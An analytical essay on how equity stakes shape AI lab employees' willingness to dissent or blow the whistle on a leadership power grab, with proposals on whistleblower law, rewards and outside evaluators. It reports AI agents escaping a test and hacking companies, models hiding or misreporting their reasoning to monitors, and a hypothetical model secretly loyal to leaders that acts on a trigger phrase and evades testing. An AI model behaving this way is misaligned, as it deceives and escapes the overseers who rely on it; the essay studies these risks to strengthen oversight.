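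The staff had a lot of money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, describes a sale of employees' shares that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An engineer with $2 million of equity at the lower valuation would have had $5.5 million at the higher one. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero.

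Signing the petition also carried little risk. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Employees could therefore threaten to leave without risking unemployment, and if the threat worked, they would keep their equity.

But employees without shares could also have wanted Altman back. The board had removed a popular chief executive without giving specific reasons, and the company seemed about to fall apart. Brockman recalled employees cancelling Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards to hear speeches, where anyone who hadn't signed the letter would probably have felt awkward.

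The 95% figure suggests that vested equity was not essential. If a fifth of the staff had joined too recently to have any, at least three quarters of these newcomers would have signed, even if everyone who refused was among them. But they had jobs and unvested equity to protect, so money may still have been a motive.

Money is a poor explanation for what Ilya Sutskever did. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and a board member, and he led the push to fire Altman, according to Fortune (2024). He then signed the petition against his own board and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. If he had mainly wanted to protect his equity, he probably wouldn't have started the crisis.

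Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* takes the petition as a sign that most employees preferred working at an ordinary startup, partly because its prospects would make their equity worth millions. That probably explains part of their support, but loyalty, peer pressure and anger at the board would have produced much the same petition, so it is only weak evidence that equity decides whom staff support.

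The petition is more worrying because staff brought back a leader whom the board had accused of misleading it, before anyone had told them what he was supposed to have done. If a board removed leaders for planning a power grab and kept its evidence confidential, the staff might bring them back too.

### Staff as "superstakeholders"

"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments. A small shareholder's vote hardly affects a takeover, so he may sell to a buyer who would make the company more profitable and more harmful, even if he'd prefer that it did no harm. Managers who fear such a takeover then put profit first themselves.

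OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by shielding their boards from shareholders. But they also gave equity to employees and large technology companies, and they could not operate without either. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they profit if the company grows, but they can also cripple it by withdrawing their labour or their computing power.

Equity changes which risks an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a lab could rush out a product with a 50% chance of tripling the company's value and a 50% chance of bankrupting it. An employee who only gets a salary could lose her job and has little to gain. An employee with $5 million of equity would end up with either $15 million or nothing, an average of $7.5 million, so she may want to take the risk. Most workers also have reason to resist the pursuit of profit because it can lead to lower wages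 and layoffs, but AI developers were in such demand that they had little to fear from either.

The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as speculative. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, also argues that the labs can't function without their researchers but, unlike the chapter, predicts that researchers will use this power for safety. It argues that staff hear more criticism than executives do, have less ego invested in past decisions, and have less incentive to maximize the share price regardless of the consequences.

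Staff surely have a stronger incentive to raise the share price now than either piece assumed, since Anthropic's employees held an average of $44 million each in equity when it listed. If the superstakeholder argument is right, staff should therefore have pushed harder for profit in 2026 than in 2023, but the most visible of them did the opposite.

### Former staff who spoke in 2024 and 2025

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 is probably the best evidence against the prediction, because he believed he would lose his vested equity by refusing. He told the New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later backed down, but he couldn't have known that it would.

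He apparently had no particular secret he wanted to reveal, but he was prepared to lose most of his wealth to be free to criticise the company later. His choice shows that a large stake doesn't silence everyone. Some former colleagues did sign, though, and his choice is little evidence of how many people a large stake does silence.

Other departing staff criticised OpenAI openly in the same month. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led its work on controlling future superhuman systems, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, suggested the company was sowing divisions among its teams. Both spoke before OpenAI promised on May 23 not to cancel anyone's vested equity.

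Somebody also gave the journalist Kelsey Piper the documents that let OpenAI cancel staff's vested equity. This is the clearest case of disclosure at an AI lab so far, and it worked within days. But staff gained from it, because the hidden terms threatened their own money, so it is weak evidence of whether they would expose a secret that could make them rich.

Twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff from their promise not to criticise it, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and they asked for more freedom to do so. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously.

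Platformer noted that the group offered few specifics. Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. His only concrete complaint to the paper was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. It is hard to tell from the letter whether the signers knew more and kept to their confidentiality agreements, or were worried about the future and had no concealed wrongdoing to report.

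In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that taking control away from OpenAI's nonprofit would betray its mission, and said that leaders had assured staff that the nonprofit's control was essential. A court can act on evidence, so the brief was closer to disclosure than an open letter is. But OpenAI had already announced the restructuring, so the brief did not expose a hidden plan.

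Any of the twelve who still held OpenAI equity were arguing against their own financial interest, since the company wanted the change partly to attract more investment. Nobody outside the group knows how many of them still held equity.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). In his resignation post, which had more than 115 million views by then, he warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

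The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $4 million over four years, waiting two more months would have brought him $500,000. He would have forfeited the other $3.5 million whether he left in September or November, so speaking in September would have cost him much less than the whole grant. But $500,000 would still have been a lot to give up when he could have published the same post in November.

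He kept his OpenAI shares, so he had not given up all his lab wealth. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), he accused the leading labs, including OpenAI, of "gaming with our lives". If governments had responded to his warning by restricting AI development, his remaining shares would probably have lost value.

Coxon was dissenting publicly, although the headline called him a whistleblower. He feared that competition would later lead Anthropic to cut corners. He had the courage to give up money, but as far as we know he never had to decide whether to expose a secret.

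### Serving staff who opposed their leaders in 2026

People who had already resigned could not lose their jobs for criticising their labs' leaders. In 2026, current employees also began to criticise their leaders, often under their own names.

One dispute at OpenAI was about Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group had announced that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to explain the company's links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI published a post stating that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*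 that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had given employees a preview of the post.

Ten days later, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more than the $25 million he had already donated. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he had been due to pay the second $25 million in the first quarter. He had missed that date before the meeting in May, so staff pressure may not have been his only reason for stopping, though his message suggests it was one of them.

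*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules and was created partly to counter Leading the Future. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups backing him. Bores defended states' right to regulate AI safety, and Brockman wanted him to lose.

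The superstakeholder argument would predict donations to the side that favors lighter regulation, since that should be good for OpenAI's shares. But there were only seven donors, and they gave about $31,000 each, around 2% of the average yearly stock pay at OpenAI. Thousands of their colleagues may have had no objection to Brockman's politics, or none strong enough to make them donate.

Anthropic's staff donated in line with their leaders' politics. Equity may have made them loyal, but their leaders already supported safety regulation, so staff who wanted it had no reason to oppose them over it.

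The largest act of dissent was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in July that called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 staff at top AI companies signed it after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. Even if all the signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff. By contrast, nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the November 2023 petition to bring Altman back.

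It is also unclear whether the letter went against the signers' financial interests. A lab's shares lose value if it slows down alone, but if every lab slows down together, the leading ones keep their lead and newcomers may find it harder to catch up. Within two months of the letter, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for pacing, so the signers had hardly broken with their leaders.

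### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI employees were speaking very freely. Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

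OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies more than once, which they dispute. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak was told, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni recalled a similar accusation and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

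Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three also denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Other employees had posted similar warnings and apparently kept their jobs, which is evidence that OpenAI wasn't punishing criticism. But those cases don't show whether it was punishing contact with outside investigators, and two of the three had been told that this contact was the problem.

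Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably made disclosure look more dangerous to the remaining staff. The three wrote that current employees were now "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Korbak says a security guard walked him out of the building. An engineer who sees that happen to a colleague will take the risk of losing her own unvested shares more seriously.

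The law might not have helped them either. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, who explains that California protects employees who take information to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who take it to the press or to private safety groups. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to such groups, and he withheld judgment on the dismissals because nobody had established what the three had shared. An engineer with evidence of a power grab would therefore be safer going to a regulator than to METR, even if she trusted METR more.

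### The November reports

Seven weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported disputes inside the two labs, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with the danger. Employees, including researchers, feared executives would choose profit over safety.

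An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a training run it had already delayed. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The sources went further than the open letters by describing models that hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Employees could probably lose their jobs for sharing this information about unreleased systems. But executives had already publicly acknowledged many of the same dangers, so the disclosures did not expose a concealed crime.

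The report appeared a week after Anthropic's "record-breaking stock market debut", as Wright (2026) calls it in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. Most of the staff's shares were still locked up, so anyone at Anthropic who spoke to Mills risked lowering the price of shares they couldn't yet sell. They could avoid risking dismissal as well by staying anonymous. We don't know how many of the sources worked at Anthropic, or whether they held any shares.

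### Do wealth and scarce skills explain the dissent?

One explanation for the change since 2023 is that staff can now afford the financial risk of speaking out. OpenAI employees had relatively few chances to sell shares before November 2023, when they rallied behind Altman. By mid-2026 they had sold far more shares, and some were openly opposing their president. Anthropic's staff had sold much less and were politically closer to their leaders.

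This fits the theory that unsold equity keeps staff loyal, but a lot else changed in those years. OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity, its AI agents hacked other companies, and warnings about extinction became common even among executives. With only two companies and two moments to compare, we can't separate these causes.

The individual cases fit less well. Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Getting rich by selling shares may have made dissent easier for others, but it was not necessary.

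Scarce skills better explain why the labs put up with dissent. Brookings quotes an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Curi reports that top researchers get favourable vesting schedules and can largely post what they like. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep such people.

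A rival that badly wants to hire a researcher may replace her unvested equity. In the worked example, replacing the $4 million that the engineer forfeited would lower her threshold for disclosure from $52.5 million to $32.5 million.

That only works if a rival still wants to hire her. A lab may happily hire someone who criticised a competitor on social media, but it will hesitate to hire someone who copied a competitor's confidential records and handed them over, even for an excellent reason. Scarce skills therefore protect staff who criticise their lab publicly much better than staff who disclose its records.

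Neither explanation accounts for why these people objected in the first place. Many of them worked on safety or policy, where worrying about AI was part of the job, and some had probably joined a lab because of such worries. Their dissent may be a poor guide to how an engineer in charge of data centres or access controls would act, and that engineer would be just as likely to come across evidence of a power grab.

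### The staff who stayed silent

Nobody can count the employees who wanted to speak out but didn't. If 100 of a lab's 2,000 employees signed an open letter, the published list of names would be the same whether only those 100 agreed with it or 1,000 agreed and 900 didn't sign because they were afraid for their jobs or shares.

A lab could learn more by running an anonymous poll on the same text as an open letter. If 40% agreed in the poll but 10% had signed the letter, about three quarters of those who agreed had not signed. The poll would not show why, though comparing staff with large and small unvested holdings would help explain it. Staff would need to trust that the poll was anonymous, which may be difficult at a lab that has just dismissed people over their handling of information.

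Resignation dates could also help test the prediction. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, left after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. If critics leave just after a vesting date more often than colleagues who leave for other reasons, equity is probably delaying them. The labs have these dates, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

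Secrets are harder to study than opinions, because outsiders don't know whether a secret exists or how many employees know it. If no employee has ever reported a power grab at an AI lab, that could be because nobody has attempted one or because everybody who knew kept quiet.

### Why exposing a power grab would be different

The dissenters of 2026 were mostly warning about a danger that their leaders openly discussed. For the engineer in the worked example, public criticism of this kind would have a much lower expected cost than disclosing the secret plan. If her lab dismissed her, she would lose $4 million of unvested stock and bear $1 million of career and legal costs. If she thinks criticism carries a 5% chance of dismissal, its expected cost is $250,000. Disclosing the secret plan would cost her $6.5 million on average, 26 times as much. Even if the dismissals at OpenAI convinced her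 that the chance was 20%, the expected cost of criticism would be only $1 million.

The dissenters also had nothing to gain from the disaster they feared, because even a large stake in the lab is worthless to someone an AI system has killed. By contrast, an engineer who expects her leaders' power grab to succeed may hope to share in the gains, though she'd be unwise to count on being paid.

They also had support from others. More than 1,000 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", and several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. But a person who learns of a secret plan may be one of 20 people the leaders chose for their loyalty, and she can't find out whether the others share her doubts without revealing her own.

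An incident involving OpenAI's agents is somewhat closer to a test, because it was a secret. The agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months without disclosing it. Some employees must have known too. Nolan recounts that independent researchers eventually made it public. The employees may have trusted the company to report it eventually, or thought it too minor to risk their jobs over, and one may have tipped off the researchers. But this was a far less dangerous secret than a power grab, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no employee exposed it.

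## Changing the terms so that a stake weighs less

In the worked example, the engineer with $10 million of lab stock would disclose her leaders' plan only if she valued stopping it at more than $52.5 million, compared with $5 million for a colleague without a stake. Much of that gap depends on terms that lawmakers or the labs could change, such as what happens to unvested shares after a dismissal.

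### Letting whistleblowers keep their shares

If the engineer were certain to keep her $4 million of unvested stock after a report, her threshold would fall to $37.5 million. It would fall to $32.5 million if she were instead paid cash for the stock at its price before the disclosure, because the later drop in price wouldn't reduce her payment. A compensation law should therefore specify which day's share price counts.

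She can't be certain that the law will protect her, though, because leaders who had seized the state would be very unlikely to obey a court order to return her shares. If disclosure cuts the plan's chance of success from 50% to 30%, even a perfect law protects her only 70% of the time, and her threshold is $42 million.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Jackson Lewis' *Senate Bill 53* (2025). It bans retaliation against staff who report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them, and it bans contracts that prevent such reports. But the enacted text, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who sets up private access for her leaders probably wouldn't qualify. Late amendments narrowed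 who is covered, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

The danger must also be of a kind the law covers. SB 53 protects reports of a risk that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury, or that damage will exceed $1 billion, from causes such as biological weapons or an AI system escaping control. A model secretly loyal to a lab's leaders would be under their control, so a report about one might qualify only if the lab had also broken another part of the law, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

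SB 53 mentions equity only to exclude a fall in its value from the $1 billion property-damage threshold. That provision doesn't address shares that a whistleblower loses.

Other staff must rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, the older California law that covers reports to the government or within the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this law applies only if they report a breach of a law or regulation. An engineer who has seen only an unusual access permission may not know which law it breaks, even though plotting to seize a state is surely illegal.

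The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. A whistleblower who was fired could get the job back, along with damages and double back pay.

The bill doesn't say whether back pay includes equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls the case law on unvested stock thin and contested, and mentions a recent ruling that stock options are not wages. It puts the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. If back pay covers only cash, double back pay for two years comes to about $1.1 million, while the engineer in the example forfeits $4 million in stock. If back pay also covers that stock, and the stock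 would have vested evenly over four years, the $2 million due in those two years is doubled, which adds $4 million.

Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the back-pay clause. They also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a whistleblower her unvested shares early, and compare its effect to that of a reward. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls for one sentence that expressly makes cancelling equity a form of illegal retaliation.

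Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August. Either will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027, when its term ends. Democrats will then hold both chambers and seem eager to investigate AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but that doesn't guarantee a clause on equity.

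The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation in any form, including financial loss, and requires full compensation, though it doesn't mention equity either. The EU's AI Act was due to extend these protections, from August 2026, to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer at a lab's Paris office could probably argue that lost stock is a financial loss, but a colleague in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American law.

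### How legal protection fails

A lab can always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the decision and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a lab punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

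Courts and agencies can also be too slow. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a federal agency took nearly four years to investigate the retaliation complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and that three more years passed before he gave his deposition. A four-year vesting schedule would have ended long before the deposition. SB 53 lets a court issue a temporary order early, which might keep an employee in her job and her shares vesting while the case continues.

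Other employees never get to court because they signed an agreement that seems to forbid them to talk. Imposing such an agreement violates American securities rules even if it silences nobody, and one company paid an $18 million penalty in a 2024 case. The federal AI bill would only make these agreements unenforceable after someone has spoken, which does little for an engineer who stays silent because she doesn't know that hers is unenforceable.

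A low number of reports may not show that the protection is failing, since there may be little to report. Tracking what happens to people who do report would be more useful. If they lose their jobs three times as often as colleagues on the same teams, or wait years for their stock, the ban on retaliation is failing, whatever reasons the labs give.

### Selling shares before there is anything to report

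Even with her unvested stock safe, the engineer would lose money if a disclosure lowered the share price. Selling all her vested shares beforehand would reduce her threshold from $52.5 million to $33 million. A listed lab could automatically sell part of each batch as it vests, and a private lab could hold a tender offer every quarter. But Sayidali and colleagues warn that controlling tender offers gives a company a lot of leverage over staff, so an outside administrator would have to run them on equal terms for everyone, including former employees who have criticised the lab.

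An employee who discovers a planned power grab might illegally sell her shares before reporting it, which would also make it easy for the lab to discredit her. Scheduling sales months in advance avoids this problem. She could still cancel the scheduled sales if she expected the power grab to make her rich, so an auditor should investigate if several people on one restricted project suddenly stop selling.

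Staff who don't want to sell could swap their shares for part of a pooled fund that holds shares in several labs. Suppose the engineer puts her $6 million of vested stock into a fund in which her own lab makes up a fifth. She then has $5.2 million at stake in her lab, including the unvested shares, and her threshold falls to $36.9 million. If a successful power grab would also wipe out the $4.8 million she holds in rival labs, her threshold falls further, to $32.1 million. But a scandal at one lab could bring strict regulation for all of them, so the fund wouldn't fully protect her from the effects of her own disclosure. Competition authorities might also dislike researchers at rival labs owning shares in each other's employers.

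A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the shares without telling their owner what he buys or sells, wouldn't help much at first. An engineer would know what she put in, and each vesting date would add more of the same stock. For the trust to reduce her stake, the trustee would have to sell the shares within a fixed period, say six months. With that rule, the trust would mainly keep her from timing the sales.

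Faster vesting combined with regular sales could bring the threshold down to $5 million in the extreme case where she holds nothing in the lab. But early wealth may attract people who mainly want to get rich quickly and would have avoided a job that paid out over ten years. It may also let the most worried employees quit, leaving fewer doubters at the lab. Nobody seems to have measured either effect at an AI lab.

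Staff may also not want to sell. Enron's employees, for example, bought most of their company stock voluntarily. If a lab's employees still hold 80% of their vested shares after two years of regular opportunities to sell, the policy has hardly changed their incentives. Selling may not change their opinions either, as the Israeli share experiment showed with voters.

### How large a reward would have to be

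A reward offsets whatever loss remains. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from penalties of more than $1 million. An engineer who puts no value on stopping the plan would need a reward of $10.5 million to disclose it, about the size of her whole stake.

| Penalty collected | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million, the most SB 53 allows per violation | None | None |
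| $18 million | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |
| $35 million | $3.5 million | $10.5 million |
| $105 million | $10.5 million | $31.5 million |

The table assumes that the reward is certain. If the engineer thinks her report has a one in four chance of earning it, the penalties have to be four times as large. An executive with ten times her stake who doesn't care about stopping the plan would need a reward of $96 million. Even if the executive were sure of receiving 30% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be $320 million.

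California doesn't pay whistleblowers a share of SB 53's penalties, and 30% of a $1 million penalty would be $300,000. The federal AI bill offers no monetary awards, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. AI employees can sometimes still use the SEC's whistleblower programme if their company has broken securities law. In their 2024 complaint, OpenAI staff claimed that the company had misled investors by breaking its public safety commitments. A similar argument might apply to a listed lab that hid a secretly loyal model from its shareholders.

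Beri and Baker favour paying AI whistleblowers more than the usual 10% to 30% of the penalty, unless the penalty is very large. They cite economic theory that the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer stands to gain and what the whistleblower stands to lose, both unusually high in AI. They also think the reward should stay below the penalty. Otherwise a company could break the law on purpose, have an employee report it, and share the profit with the employee.

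A percentage of the penalty is worth nothing if the government collects none, which is quite likely after an attempted coup. Prosecutors might want prison sentences rather than fines, the lab might go bankrupt, or the authorities might stop the plan quietly and never bring a case. A fixed reward, paid for evidence that proves correct, would avoid this. In the example it would have to be $15 million, since there is still a 30% chance that the leaders win and nobody pays it. The money could come from a fund that labs pay into and an outside trustee controls.

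### "Protect or Pay?" and the risk of offering too little

A reward that is too small may be worse than none, according to one of the two researchers who ran the 2015 study "Protect or Pay?". Guthrie and Taylor asked 283 working American adults to imagine that their company appeared to be committing fraud. Some were offered no money for reporting it within the company, some a percentage of their salary, and some a percentage of the fraud amount. Half of each group also read that the company would protect them from retaliation.

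According to NC State's *Protections, Not Money, Can Boost Internal Corporate Whistleblowing*, protection made people significantly more willing to report, mostly if they trusted the company. Offering them money made no significant difference. The researchers then offered everybody a much larger sum, and only the people who had already been offered money became more willing to report.

Taylor concludes that the first offer led people to treat reporting as a financial decision, so they might stay silent if they found the sum too low. This is plausible, but the study found only that small offers didn't increase reporting, not that they reduced it. The participants also imagined reporting to their own company. At an AI lab, that would mean the promise of protection came from the same leaders an engineer suspects of planning a coup.

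This suggests that a token reward of $300,000 would be a poor compromise at an AI lab. It would cover 3% of what an indifferent engineer would need to come forward, and it might make an engineer with a conscience wonder why she should give up millions for so little. A high minimum reward would be safer than a percentage of small penalties.

### False reports

Large rewards could also attract people with no real evidence. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, about one for every 530 tips, though many of the awards probably relate to tips from earlier years. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely succeed, which requires enough staff to sort through them. Courts did not find the healthcare fraud suits discussed earlier to be frivolous more often than other suits, which offers some reassurance.

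Protection alone can cause the same problem. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found in a laboratory experiment that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but baseless reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Suppose complete protection of the engineer's stock brought in so many weak reports that her own became half as likely to stop the plan. Her threshold would then be $55 million, slightly worse than with no protection. If investigators open a much smaller share of reports after a reward or a new protection begins, the agency needs to add investigators before it encourages more reports.

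Another common objection to whistleblower rewards is that employees will go straight to the government for the money instead of letting their company fix the problem. Iwasaki argues in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* that this fear is exaggerated because people who care about others are motivated to report both internally and externally. If employees were reporting a power grab, going straight to an outside authority would be an advantage anyway.

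### Outside evaluators

These measures all try to change the minds of people who hold shares. Labs' work could also be opened to inspection by people who hold none. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put outside evaluators inside the labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

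An evaluator with no stake has a threshold of $5 million if the other numbers in the example stay the same. But an auditor hired by the lab wants to be hired again, and she may also hope for a job there. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of a job that comes with $10 million of stock, and would lose that chance by speaking up, her threshold rises to $15 million. Evaluators should therefore hold no lab shares and be required to wait, perhaps two years, before joining a lab they have inspected.

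It would be better if a regulator chose the evaluators and paid them from a fee on all the labs. One hundred evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.02% of the value of Anthropic's staff options and stock units at its listing. Hashim and colleagues report that three bills before Congress in early December would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced AI. Such a regulator could hire the evaluators, but it would help little if the government were part of the plot.

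Independent evaluators can do little if they can't see the evidence. A model secretly loyal to the lab's leaders might pass every test and act on that loyalty only when they used a particular phrase. The leaders could also keep a private copy that evaluators never received. To notice either, evaluators would need training records, a list of everyone with access to each model, and logs of changes to the monitoring systems. They would also need to talk to staff without a manager present. Labs can currently cut off outside testers by suspending their accounts, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, so the law would have to guarantee access.

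A whistleblower law would have to protect outside evaluators too. Gitau and colleagues explain that the federal AI bill covers a lab's own employees and contractors, but not people who work for a separate testing organisation. Narrow definitions like this have excluded whistleblowers before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary and not the listed company itself. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

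Testing evaluators is the best way to find out whether they would notice a power grab. With the board's consent, a regulator could plant ten harmless but suspicious access permissions in a lab's systems and count how many the evaluators find and report. If they find only two of the ten, the lab should not rely on them.

### Paying some staff in cash

Evaluators are unlikely to know a lab's systems as well as the people who run them, so labs could also stop paying equity to the staff who control access, security and monitoring. Staff paid in cash wouldn't lose money if the share price fell or gain any if the plan succeeded, but they would still lose money if they were dismissed. If the lab replaces the engineer's stock with salary, and she would still lose $4 million of future pay with her job, her threshold is $25 million. A contract that guaranteed her half of that pay after a dismissal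 would lower the threshold to $15 million. She could still be biased towards the lab, just as the advisers in the experiment on company valuations were biased even on a fixed fee.

Labs will object that they need equity to hire and keep researchers. This is a good argument against replacing everyone's equity, but a much weaker one against replacing it for the few people who control the most sensitive systems. Anthropic's restricted stock units were worth about $16 million per employee at the listing. Replacing that amount with cash for 100 people would cost $1.6 billion, or 1.4% of what the company expected to keep from its share sales.

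Some of those 100 people would still prefer stock, particularly if they expected its price to rise, and a rival could offer it. A rule covering the same jobs at every lab would prevent this. If these jobs stayed empty for months or attracted only weaker candidates, the cash pay would be too low. Lawmakers would also have to check who really has access, because leaders planning a power grab could give the sensitive work to a loyal engineer with a different job title and a large equity grant.
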